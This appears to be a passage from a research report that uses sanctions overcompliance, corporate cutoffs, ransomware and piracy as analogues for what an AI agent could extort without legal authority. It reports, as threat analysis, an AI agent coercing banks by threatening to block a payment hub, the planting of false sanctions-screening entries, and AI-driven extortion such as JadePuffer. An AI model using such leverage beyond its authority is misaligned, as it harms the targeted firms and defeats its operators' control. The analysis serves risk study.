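The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Karim Khan's court email address. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* records that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied any "cessation of services to the ICC". Taken literally, his denial covers a withdrawal from the court as a whole, but not the loss of one official's account. In October 2025 a Microsoft spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that nothing prevented the company from serving the court in future. By the end of that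 month the court had confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to a German open-source alternative.

On 18 August 2026 the United States added Tomoko Akane, president of the International Criminal Court, to its sanctions list, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026). In September CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had ended its contracts with the court. Days later Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had also stopped working with the court. Both outlets are Russian, and the court is seeking the arrest of Russia's president, so their reports need independent confirmation. If the CNews report is right,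 a European supplier stopped serving the whole court while the sanctions still covered only individuals.

The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself on 9 October, while three of its judges were suing to overturn their own sanctions listings, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. On the same day, the Treasury issued a licence that lets American technology companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. But Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a Finnish news report from November, describes the sanctions as blocking Microsoft services and seriously hampering the court's daily work.

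The sources also disagree about timing. Sputnik's report gives no end date for the licence, but *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the EU to act before it expires, and *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) refers to a six-month ultimatum. There may be several licences with different terms. Companies may also have withdrawn services that a licence allows, but none of these reports establishes that.

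Reboul wants the European Commission to activate the Blocking Statute, a 1996 law that forbids EU companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Suppose the Vienna bank puts the chance of losing its dollar access over a client at 1 in 5,000. Its expected loss is then $400,000 a year against a profit of $200,000, so it drops the client. If Europe fined banks $1 million for doing this, the bank would keep the client only if it thought the chance of being fined was above 20%. European authorities would therefore have to enforce the statute regularly to counter a threat that American authorities almost never carry out.

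The sanctions have clearly harmed court officials, but there is little sign of a concession. Prost told the Associated Press that the sanctioned staff were "absolutely undeterred and unfettered", though officials would probably say this whether or not it was true. Another judge, Nicolas Guillou, was more worried that the hundreds of people not on the list might avoid a decision out of fear, which would be very hard to observe. The targets also have reason to doubt that giving way would bring relief. Sanctions on Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, ended only after Joe Biden became president.

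### Obedience without a power to penalise

Firms do more than the law requires partly because they cannot tell where its requirements end. Zoé Paris of the Coalition for the International Criminal Court said that its staff ask themselves every day what terms such as "material support" mean. OFAC's strict liability makes firms more cautious, since an honest mistake can still lead to a fine.

Firms also expect one another to refuse business. The lenders who avoided dollar loans to Russia worried about what a correspondent bank might do, and the correspondent worried about OFAC. A threat can spread this way to firms that have never dealt with OFAC, as long as someone further along the chain has a reason to be afraid. Companies sometimes drop customers when no sanction is in view, so penalties can't be the only reason for refusing business, but they are the explanation that best fits the evidence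 on banks.

An AI agent or a rogue employee running a payment hub could try to create the same fear by threatening to block any bank that served the timber exporter. Suppose the hub's operator can restore service within a day, and a lost day costs the Vienna bank $1 million. Ignoring the cost of checks, the bank would gain from dropping its client only if the chance of a block exceeded 20%. When it feared losing dollar access for good, a chance of 1 in 10,000 was enough to justify dropping the client. The coercer would therefore have to catch and block at least one in five of the banks that defied it, and each block would help the operator find the coercer. The US Treasury threatens a large loss that nobody can quickly reverse, so thousands of firms obey it even though it never investigates them.

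An actor without this power might do better to exploit the fear of someone else's penalties. Banks screen customers by name and gain little from defending a small customer, so a false entry in a screening database could lead several banks to refuse an innocent company. The company would suffer much as if a government had sanctioned it, at least until someone compared the entry with OFAC's public list. Using this as leverage would be harder, because the coercer would have to tell the company what it wanted, and a company that knew the entry was false could take the evidence to its bank instead of complying.

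## Case reports of companies cutting off customers without a legal order

Since 2010, payment firms, a web-security company, a satellite operator and several software suppliers have also cut off customers whom no government had sanctioned or ordered them to drop. None of these companies has a sanctions office or a police force, so their experience is a better guide than the US Treasury's to what a network position can achieve without a state's powers. Unlike an AI agent, however, they are all legal persons with property, contracts and lawyers.

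### Where a company gets its authority

A hosting company can switch off a customer's website because it owns the machines and employs the staff who carry out the decision. The customer has usually accepted terms of service that list prohibited uses, let the company suspend accounts and limit its liability for mistakes.

A company can usually refuse a new contract as well. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the US Supreme Court recognised a private trader's right to choose its customers, provided it was not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Anti-discrimination law also limits this right, and some utilities have a duty to serve everyone. The 1996 law that protects American internet firms from liability for users' posts also protects them when they remove material in good faith.

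The state also protects the company from retaliation. After PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, sympathisers flooded PayPal's website with traffic. US prosecutors charged 14 people over the attack, and 13 pleaded guilty in 2013.

An AI agent exercises the company's authority when it follows its instructions. If it exceeds them, it has only operational access, like a rogue employee.

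### WikiLeaks and the card companies

In November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing 250,000 US diplomatic cables. Visa, MasterCard and PayPal soon announced they would stop processing donations to WikiLeaks, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication. PayPal cited its policy against encouraging illegal activity. The State Department had told WikiLeaks that it was breaking the law, but no court had ruled on this. In January 2011 the Treasury declined to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list for lack of evidence.

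The companies made no public demand. WikiLeaks said the blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue, and in 2011 it temporarily suspended publishing to raise money. It also began to accept bitcoin, which no card company could block.

WikiLeaks had more success in Iceland, where Valitor processed card payments for DataCell, the firm that collected WikiLeaks' donations. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Valitor had ended DataCell's contract unlawfully. It ordered Valitor to resume processing within 15 days or pay 800,000 krónur (about $6,800) a day, according to Computerworld's *WikiLeaks donations by Visa ruled OK in Iceland* (2013). WikiLeaks and DataCell then sued for 9 billion krónur in damages, according to WL Central's *WikiLeaks and DataCell sue Visa/Valitor for 9 billion ISK* (2013). A district court awarded about 1.2 billion krónur, or $10 million, in 2019, and Valitor planned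 to appeal, according to Cyberianz (2019), a blog relaying Icelandic press reports.

Valitor lost because it had a contract and no valid ground for ending it. The ruling came more than two years after the blockade began and applied to only one payment processor, in a small country. In November 2012, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to stop card companies from refusing such payments, but the Commission let the refusals continue, according to EDRi's *Iceland's Supreme Court lifted the financial blocking of Wikileaks*.

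### Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is an online forum known for organised harassment. In August 2022 one of its members falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers came to her home. She started a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Cloudflare protected the forum from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to knock it offline.

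Cloudflare at first argued that it should not police content and preferred to act on a court order. On 3 September, 12 days into the campaign, it dropped the forum, citing an "immediate threat to human life". It had contacted the police in several countries but found the legal process too slow, and it denied that public pressure was the direct cause. Other suppliers, including the Russian firm DDoS-Guard, soon dropped the forum too.

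Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, measured the effects by comparing the days before 3 September with the days after. They collected the forum's entire public record of 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users since 2013, as well as posts from its Telegram channels and its main rival, Lolcow Farm. They also used estimates of web traffic from July to December 2022.

The forum's activity fell by only about 20% after Cloudflare stopped serving it, because the site was still available at a Russian address. Activity collapsed after DDoS-Guard also stopped serving it two days later, and by 18 September every address was down. The forum was inactive for a week, came back, and was inactive for another week in October when Zayo, one of about 15 top-tier internet carriers, blocked it. The owner built his own protection against attacks, moved the site to a hosting company he had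 founded and sent its traffic through other carriers.

By the end of the year the forum had stabilized at about half its earlier posts, active users and traffic. A random day from the earlier period would have more posts than a random day from the later one about 19 times out of 20. Lolcow Farm showed no significant change.

About 5,200 regulars had written 80% of the posts before the disruption, and 49% of them stayed, compared with 13% of occasional posters. Publicity also attracted nearly 1,500 newcomers, and during the first two weeks their posts scored 2 to 2.5 times higher for toxicity than before.

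A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the companies' decisions from those of the hostile attacks and publicity in the same weeks. Vu and colleagues also had no data on offline harassment, which the campaigners wanted to stop. They concluded that cutting a forum off from its suppliers is unlikely to work well unless somebody also arrests, enjoins or deters the people who maintain the forum.

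Harica, a Greek company, issues the security certificates that let users verify a dark-web site. In May 2023 it gave Kiwi Farms three days to find another provider, but it postponed the decision because somebody pointed out that only one other organisation in the world issued such certificates.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX's Starlink satellites have carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications since 2022. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol in Crimea. *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* (Copp, 2023) reports that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused because he feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. SpaceX had no military contract at the time.

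Late that month Musk also ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive, according to a Reuters investigation that ARISE News summarises. Staff switched off at least 100 terminals, and drones lost their connections. A Ukrainian official blamed the blackout for the failure to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, a town Ukraine later recaptured. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error.

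If the report is right, the company's chief changed the course of a battle without demanding anything from Ukraine. Employees were reportedly stunned by his order but carried it out, which shows how much authority a chief has over the people who run a company's network.

In September 2022 SpaceX demanded that the Pentagon pay for Ukraine's Starlink service, writing that it could not do so itself indefinitely and putting the cost at nearly $400 million for the next 12 months (autoevolution, *Musk's SpaceX Wants the Pentagon to Pay for Its Critical Satellite Services*). In October Musk threatened to stop funding the service. The Pentagon confirmed that it was in talks with SpaceX but said it was also looking at other options, and Musk dropped the threat a day later (Barton (2022), *Elon Musk retreats from demand for help with funding Starlink in Ukraine*). By June 2023 SpaceX had a Pentagon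 contract for the service (Inquirer (2023), *SpaceX's Starlink wins Pentagon contract for satellite services to Ukraine*).

In February 2026, at the request of Ukraine's defence minister, SpaceX switched off every Starlink terminal in Ukraine except those on a list approved by the ministry. Russian troops had been using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men, and by the end of 2025 they were fitting Starlink antennas to attack drones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) found some early evidence of Russian retreats east of Zaporizhzhia after the cut-off. SpaceX could turn off terminals by itself, but it needed the ministry to identify which ones belonged to Ukrainians.

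### Microsoft and two very different customers

On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended its services to Nayara in India. Nayara said the suspension was based on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported, and asked the Delhi High Court to intervene. The court issued a notice, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025).

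Microsoft neither demanded nor gained anything from Nayara. Microsoft was in talks with the EU about keeping the service running, so the lawsuit may not have been its only reason for restoring it. The effect of the cutoff on the refinery is hard to isolate, because Nayara was also losing ships and running short of storage. The case resembles the overcompliance of banks, but Nayara's contract gave it a quick way to challenge the cutoff.

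Two months later, Microsoft acted against an Israeli military intelligence unit without any sanctions to cite. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the story. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

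The unit had apparently already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Israeli officials said they had backed up the data and suffered no operational damage, though they probably would not have disclosed any. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company gave the defence ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. That could have led to negotiations, but the ministry apparently preferred to change suppliers.

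### Game stores and their payment processors

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop processing payments for stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Within days Valve removed many titles from Steam, the largest store for PC games, and banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks. Itch.io, a smaller store, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, and later restored some of the free ones.

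Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring any restriction. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly, but that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that might damage the card company's brand. Both accounts can be true, since Mastercard makes rules for banks and processors, which enforce them on stores.

A hypothetical store that gets 2% of its revenue from the disputed games and 80% from card payments does better to remove the games if it thinks the chance of losing card payments is above 2.5%. Campaigners and processors can therefore get the games removed without proving that a cut-off is likely.

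### AI companies and Chinese-owned customers

OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China and other places it does not support in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence agencies, and that they could use its models to build competing ones.

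Anthropic's rule closely resembles the 50 percent rule that OFAC applies to sanctioned owners, but it is enforced very differently. A bank that ignores OFAC's rule risks a fine, whereas Anthropic has to find hidden owners itself and can do little to a reseller beyond closing its accounts and suing. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Customers who did not want to evade the rule could use Chinese models instead.

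### Ending a service and winning a concession

| Case | Who decided | Stated ground | Demand | What the target did | Courts and governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Card and payment companies | Policy on illegal activity (PayPal) | None public | Sued; took bitcoin | Iceland ruled against Valitor |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Cloudflare, then other suppliers | Threat to life; terms of use | None | Rebuilt its own systems | No court order |
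| Starlink at Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters | None; SpaceX disputes the report | None | Recaptured the area later | None known; Ukraine's government declined to comment on the 2025 report |
| Starlink funding, 2022 | SpaceX | Cost | Payment by the Pentagon | Negotiated; looked for alternatives | Pentagon contract in 2023 |
| Starlink in Russian hands, 2026 | SpaceX and Ukraine | Unapproved terminals | None | Some reported retreats | Ukraine had asked for it |
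| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | None | Sued | Service back before the hearing |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Ban on mass surveillance | Compliance with the terms | Moved its data | No reported court challenge |
| Game stores, 2025 | Processors, citing card rules | Risk to the brand | Removal of certain games | Removed or hid them | No order to the processors |
| Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | Anthropic | Security risks | None | Used other models or false accounts | No reported challenge |

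The payment companies' pressure on the game stores is the clearest success. The stores knew which games to remove and could expect to keep their card payments if they did. The payment companies also did ongoing business with the stores, so a promise to keep serving them was easy to believe.

The Pentagon eventually paid SpaceX, but probably not because of Musk's threat. He had withdrawn it months earlier, and the Pentagon wanted the service, which SpaceX had asked to be paid for. At most, the episode reminded American officials how much Ukraine depended on one supplier.

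Most of the other companies wanted to drop a customer or stop a particular use of their product, and they gave the customer little reason to concede. The campaigners against Kiwi Farms arguably had more leverage than Cloudflare. They could threaten Cloudflare's reputation and offer to stop campaigning once it acted, even though they had no access to its network and no authority over it. Cloudflare changed its position within days, whatever its exact reasons, while the forum's owner never gave in.

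### How far the power is the companies' own

Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control of essential infrastructure gives companies structural power, including the power to set the terms of governments' access to AI. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, calls private companies' ability to end a state's surveillance programme a "kill switch". Speed is part of this power. Vu and colleagues estimate that companies could do in hours what would take a regulator months if it had to go to court before each step against a forum.

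Companies can arguably refuse business only as long as governments let them. Courts in Iceland and India gave customers a remedy when suppliers cut them off. After the Crimea refusal, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the military needed assurances that commercial services would be available in wartime. Governments can also give companies direct orders, as the United States has done with AI companies.

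Recent banking rules are good evidence for this reply, because governments wrote them to stop refusals they disliked. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to look for institutions that had turned customers away over their politics, religion or lawful business, and to penalise them where appropriate. Two months later, two federal regulators proposed to bar their examiners from pressing banks to drop customers over reputational risk. A 2023 Florida law had already made it an unsafe banking practice to refuse customers because of their political opinions. In the United Kingdom, payment firms must now give most customers 90 days' notice and specific reasons before ending a contract signed since 28 April 2026.

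These rules leave banks much freedom to refuse customers. The British rule delays a refusal but does not forbid it, and an American bank can still turn away a customer who looks unprofitable or likely to default. The rules also do not apply to satellite coverage or protection from denial-of-service attacks. A government can take away a company's power to refuse, but usually only after a company has used it. The Pentagon, for example, signed a contract with SpaceX months after the battle at Beryslav had ended.

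## Payment and incident records of ransomware

Ransomware groups want money, whereas most of the companies that cut off a customer only wanted to end the relationship. The groups take control of a victim's data or computers, then offer to restore access or keep the copied data private. They have no legal authority, no court will enforce their promises, and police in many countries are looking for them. Victims still paid them more than $800 million in 2025, so an actor with operational access but no legal authority can win concessions, at least financial ones.

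### Selling access and selling silence

A ransomware attacker encrypts the victim's files so that only someone with a secret key can read them. The attacker can then offer to sell the key, which can undo the harm. Groups commonly decrypt a few sample files for free, so the victim can test the offer before paying.

The victim's losses grow each day its systems are down, and *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models the bargaining on that basis. It notes that victims can usually haggle over the ransom, and that the Conti group looked up victims' finances in public sources and adjusted its demands.

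Attackers have more trouble getting victims to pay for keeping stolen data secret than for unlocking files. A victim cannot check that an attacker has destroyed every copy of a file, and paying rarely removes the victim's legal duty to tell regulators and customers about the theft. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with attackers on victims' behalf, has seen these payments become less common. Its report *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first mass data-theft campaign by the group CL0P, in early 2021. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when attackers had stolen data without locking anything, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

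### How much victims pay, and how many pay

The best official totals come from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other financial firms. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) counts 1,512 incidents and about $1.1 billion in payments for 2023, both record highs. For 2024 it counts 1,476 incidents and about $734 million in payments, with a median payment of about $155,000.

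Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, produced the main estimate of ransomware payments for 2025. It found about $820 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, and expected the total to reach $900 million as it identified more payments. Its total for 2024 grew in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million, so the apparent 8% fall from 2024 to 2025 may disappear.

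Neither total is complete. FinCEN sees only what financial firms notice and report, and it counts attempted payments as well as completed ones. Its yearly figures imply a three-year total of nearly $2.5 billion, but its summary gives "more than $2.1 billion".

Victims report even less to law enforcement. The FBI's complaint centre recorded 3,156 ransomware complaints for 2024 but only about $12.5 million in losses, less than 2% of FinCEN's total for that year. FBI agents who infiltrated the Hive group's systems in 2022 found that only about a fifth of its victims had reported the attack to law enforcement.

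FinCEN cannot say what share of victims pay, because financial firms rarely hear from those who refuse. The estimates below come from Chainalysis; Coveware's latest quarterly report, *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026); two companies cited in Trent's *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (2026); and a survey covered in SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

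| Source of the estimate | Whom it counts | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Known victims, many of them named by the attackers | 2025 | About 28% |
| Coveware | Its own clients | Third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% |
| GuidePoint | Victims it negotiated for | Third quarter of 2026 | Under 21% |
| Verizon | Ransomware victims among the breaches it examined | 2026 report | 31% |
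| Proofpoint | Organisations that answered its survey | 2026 | 54% |

Experts at negotiating firms often advise clients not to pay. Survey answers depend on what employees know and are willing to admit. Under-reporting can bias the payment rate in either direction, since the data may omit both companies that pay quietly and companies that restore their files from a backup without calling anyone.

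Even so, the payment rate is falling. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's figures as 78.9% for 2022, 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025. The last drop probably exaggerates the change in victims' behaviour. Claimed attacks rose 50% in 2025, which would have cut the rate to about 43% even if the number of payments had stayed the same. Groups can invent attacks, and they mostly name victims who have not paid. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* suggests that a rise in posts naming victims could itself be a sign that fewer are paying.

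### What stands in for courts and police

Many ransomware groups work like franchises. The operators supply the software, the brand and the website, and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. A victim may deal with a group only once, but can use the brand to find out how the group treated earlier victims. FinCEN identified 267 kinds of ransomware in three years, and the ten highest-earning kinds brought in about $1.5 billion.

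Negotiators keep track of which groups supply working keys, and a group with a bad record will find it harder to get paid. The private judges in Milgrom and colleagues' model played roughly the same role for merchants. But a good record is no guarantee. In January 2020, attackers using a strain that Coveware considered fairly reliable vanished for several weeks during a negotiation, then said a virus had made the whole team ill. Coveware took this for an excuse, but later concluded that the group had probably been working where COVID-19 first broke out and might well have caught it.

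Ransomware groups also run leak sites, where they publish the files of victims who refuse to pay. This punishes those victims and shows future victims that the threat is real.

Some criminal forums hear disputes and hold deposits. DarkSide had left 22 bitcoin with a Russian-language forum, and when the group shut down in May 2021, its affiliates claimed their unpaid shares from the deposit. The deposit protected only other criminals, because victims could not file claims.

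Cryptocurrency lets ransomware groups collect payments that no bank can refuse or reverse. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the payments reported to FinCEN, even though investigators can follow it on a public ledger. Monero is harder to trace, but only 2% of the reports mentioned it, perhaps because victims find bitcoin easier to buy. The groups still need somebody to turn their coins into ordinary money, and FinCEN penalised one exchange, BTC-e, as early as 2017.

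Finally, the groups need a country that won't arrest them. Many of the best-known ones have operated from Russia, which does not extradite its citizens, and they usually avoid victims in former Soviet states. They depend on a state to protect them from retaliation, and an AI agent running on its operator's servers has no comparable protection.

### What three victims got for their money

Colonial Pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. It shut its pipeline for five days in May 2021 after DarkSide encrypted some of its office computers, and it quickly paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. DarkSide sent a decryption tool that worked, but so slowly that Colonial also relied on its own backups.

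A month later the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin, because the FBI had obtained the key to the wallet that held them. The price of bitcoin had fallen, so they were worth only about $2.3 million. DarkSide had broadly kept its promise, but the attackers still lost most of the money. The choice of target had given the group more leverage but had also led it to close sooner. It had announced its closure before the bitcoin were recovered, blaming American pressure.

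Change Healthcare was a hub for claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, handling about 15 billion transactions a year. In February 2024, an affiliate of the group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, encrypted its systems and stole patient data. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and many hospitals went unpaid.

Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million. ALPHV's operators apparently kept the affiliate's share, posted a fake police notice and disappeared. The affiliate complained on a forum and said it still had the data. In April another group, RansomHub, posted some of the files and demanded a further payment. UnitedHealth had paid for a promise from ALPHV, which did not control everyone who held the files. Rebuilding the systems took months, and the attack cost the company about $3 billion that year.

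PowerSchool, whose software holds records on tens of millions of schoolchildren, paid a ransom after an attacker stole data in December 2024. It received a video that appeared to show the attacker deleting the data, but in May 2025 school districts in the United States and Canada received new demands based on the same data. Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty over the original extortion, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

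Famous cases make criminals look less reliable than they are, because kept promises are rarely reported. SC Media reports that in Proofpoint's survey, 22% of British organisations that paid faced another extortion attempt, so a large majority did not. However, FinCEN found that some groups reopened negotiations after the first payment, often to demand more.

A ransomware group can break its promise to delete stolen data without the victim finding out for years. When police seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found data that the group had promised to delete in return for payment. According to Coveware, many advisers had recommended paying because LockBit had a strong financial reason to keep its promises. That argument assumes that breaking a promise would damage the group's reputation, but LockBit risked little by keeping a copy that nobody outside the group could see.

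A group may also be unable to keep a secret even if it intends to. After an attack in June 2026 on Klue, a business software company, someone reportedly paid a ransom to have the stolen data deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have kept the victims' names and samples of the data. Coveware reported that chat logs leaked later that year from the Silent Ransom Group, which targets law firms, identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases private.

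### A rising risk of shutdown

If bargaining theory is right, tougher enforcement should make victims less willing to pay and give the remaining extortionists more reason to cheat. ALPHV's behaviour fits the second prediction. In December 2023, the FBI seized several of the group's websites and gave victims a decryption tool. Less than three months later, the group took UnitedHealth's ransom payment and vanished.

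But the size of the $22 million payment may have mattered as much as the threat of another raid. According to FinCEN, ALPHV took in $395.3 million from 353 incidents, or about $1.1 million each, so this payment was worth about 20 average attacks.

LockBit tried to carry on. In May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as its leader and sanctioned him. Britain's National Crime Agency reported that the number of active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. It also found that 114 of the 194 had apparently never received a ransom, so working under a well-known brand did not guarantee affiliates an income.

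Payments reported to FinCEN fell by a third in 2024, after the operations against the two groups, while the number of incidents fell by only 2%. According to TechTarget, Chainalysis said law enforcement played a critical role in the decline, but it also observed new strains built from rebranded or leaked code. By the third quarter of 2026, no group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases. Many of the newer groups are small and have no reputation to protect, which gives victims less reason to trust them.

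The theory predicts this, but there are other explanations for the fall in payments. The Record also attributes it to better preparation by companies and closer scrutiny by regulators, either of which would reduce payments even if victims trusted the attackers as much as before.

Sanctions can force a ransomware group to hide its name, which prevents it from using its record to reassure victims. The US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian group, in December 2019, so American victims risked breaking the law by paying it. Evil Corp then switched from one kind of ransomware to another. In 2022 the security firm Mandiant concluded that hackers linked to the group were using LockBit's software, probably to hide who they were.

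OFAC warned in 2020 and 2021 that strict liability also applies to victims who pay a sanctioned group. The agency treats a prompt report to the police as grounds for leniency, which gives victims an incentive to come forward. A victim that has paid such a group by mistake may still prefer to stay quiet.

Most private companies can still legally pay ransoms to groups that are not under sanctions. North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies from paying. Since May 2025, Australia has required larger businesses to report any ransom payment within 72 hours. In July 2025, the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

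Such bans work like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example. They should deter attackers who know about the ban and believe the victim will obey it. But refusing to pay can be expensive. MGM Resorts did not pay after a 2023 attack and put its damage at more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. There is little evidence so far on whether the bans in the two American states have reduced attacks.

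International cooperation has also been uneven. In 2023, members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of governments led by the United States, declared that their national governments should not pay ransoms. The initiative has since grown to 76 countries and organisations, but its October 2026 summit ended without a joint statement, according to *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso, 2026).

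### Criminals who use AI models

In 2025 criminals used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. The model calculated a ransom for each victim, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to CyberInsider's *Claude AI abused for writing ransomware and running extortion campaigns*.

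Models have since taken on more of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group who used Claude to steal data, then demanded payment not to leak it. They posted data stolen from one technology provider on a public website to pressure it to pay. They used access to another software company to reach the data of about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all of that work. A central supplier is a valuable target because one theft threatens many companies. Across the cyber operations in the report, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

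In November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described an attack that a human operator and an AI agent carried out together.

JadePuffer, which the security firm Sysdig named and described in July 2026, is the case closest to an AI running its own extortion. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, assesses it as the first documented extortion operation that a language model drove from beginning to end. The agent encrypted 1,342 settings records belonging to a company and left a ransom note with a bitcoin address and an email address. But it never saved the encryption key, so the company could not have recovered the records by paying.

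The bitcoin address appears as a standard example in technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. It also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin and that somebody regularly empties. Clark could not tell whether that person was the attacker or someone unconnected to the attack.

Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) objects that a person still directed the model, and that this person was unskilled. The missing key supports the second point. A more careful operator could have saved it, so the failure does not show that an AI agent is incapable of offering relief. None of these accounts describes an AI that kept a ransom or wanted one for its own purposes, and where victims paid, people collected the money.

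## Shipping and ransom records of armed groups on sea routes

A careful ransomware victim can restore data from a backup, but shipowners had no such substitute for the ships and sailors that Somali pirates held. The pirates had no legal right to anything they seized, yet shipowners paid them hundreds of millions of dollars. Yemen's Houthi movement was more ambitious and later tried to decide which ships could pass through the same seas.

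### What Somali pirates earned and what they cost

Somali pirates collected between $339 million and $413 million in ransoms from 2005 to 2012, according to the World Bank's *Pirate Trails*. The average ransom rose from about $2.2 million in 2009 to $5 million in 2011, when the pirates took in more than $150 million, their highest annual total. By then, the average captivity had reached eight months (Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy, 2018).

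The World Bank's *The Pirates of Somalia* (2013) counts 3,741 captured sailors, some held for as long as 1,178 days. Between 82 and 97 died in attacks, in captivity or during rescue attempts.

The same report compares trade between countries whose shortest sea route crosses the Arabian Sea with trade between countries that use other routes. Trade on the affected routes fell by 7.4%, the equivalent of a 1.1% tax on every cargo. The world economy lost about $18 billion a year, give or take $6 billion, which is over 300 times the average of $53 million a year that pirates received in ransoms.

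Most of that harm gave the pirates no leverage. Shipowners spent money on guards or longer routes because of the pirates, but the pirates had no way to sell them safe passage instead. The pirates could bargain only over ships they had already captured.

### How the two sides kept their bargains

Once the pirates had anchored a ship off the Somali coast, their negotiator came aboard to estimate its value. London law firms could be working for the owner within 30 minutes of a hijacking. One seafarers' representative told World Bank investigators that the two sides signed the final ransom agreement. The pirates then counted the cash on board with machines that detect forged notes, and left.

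No court would enforce a ransom agreement, but insurers keep track of how kidnappers behave. In an article for SIOE, a society of institutional economists, the political economist Anja Shortland explains that about 20 underwriters at Lloyd's of London dominate the market for kidnap insurance. They share information, so a kidnapper who will never deal with the same family again still builds up a record with the people who pay. According to Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, the insurers' consultants also check that the person demanding money holds a live hostage.

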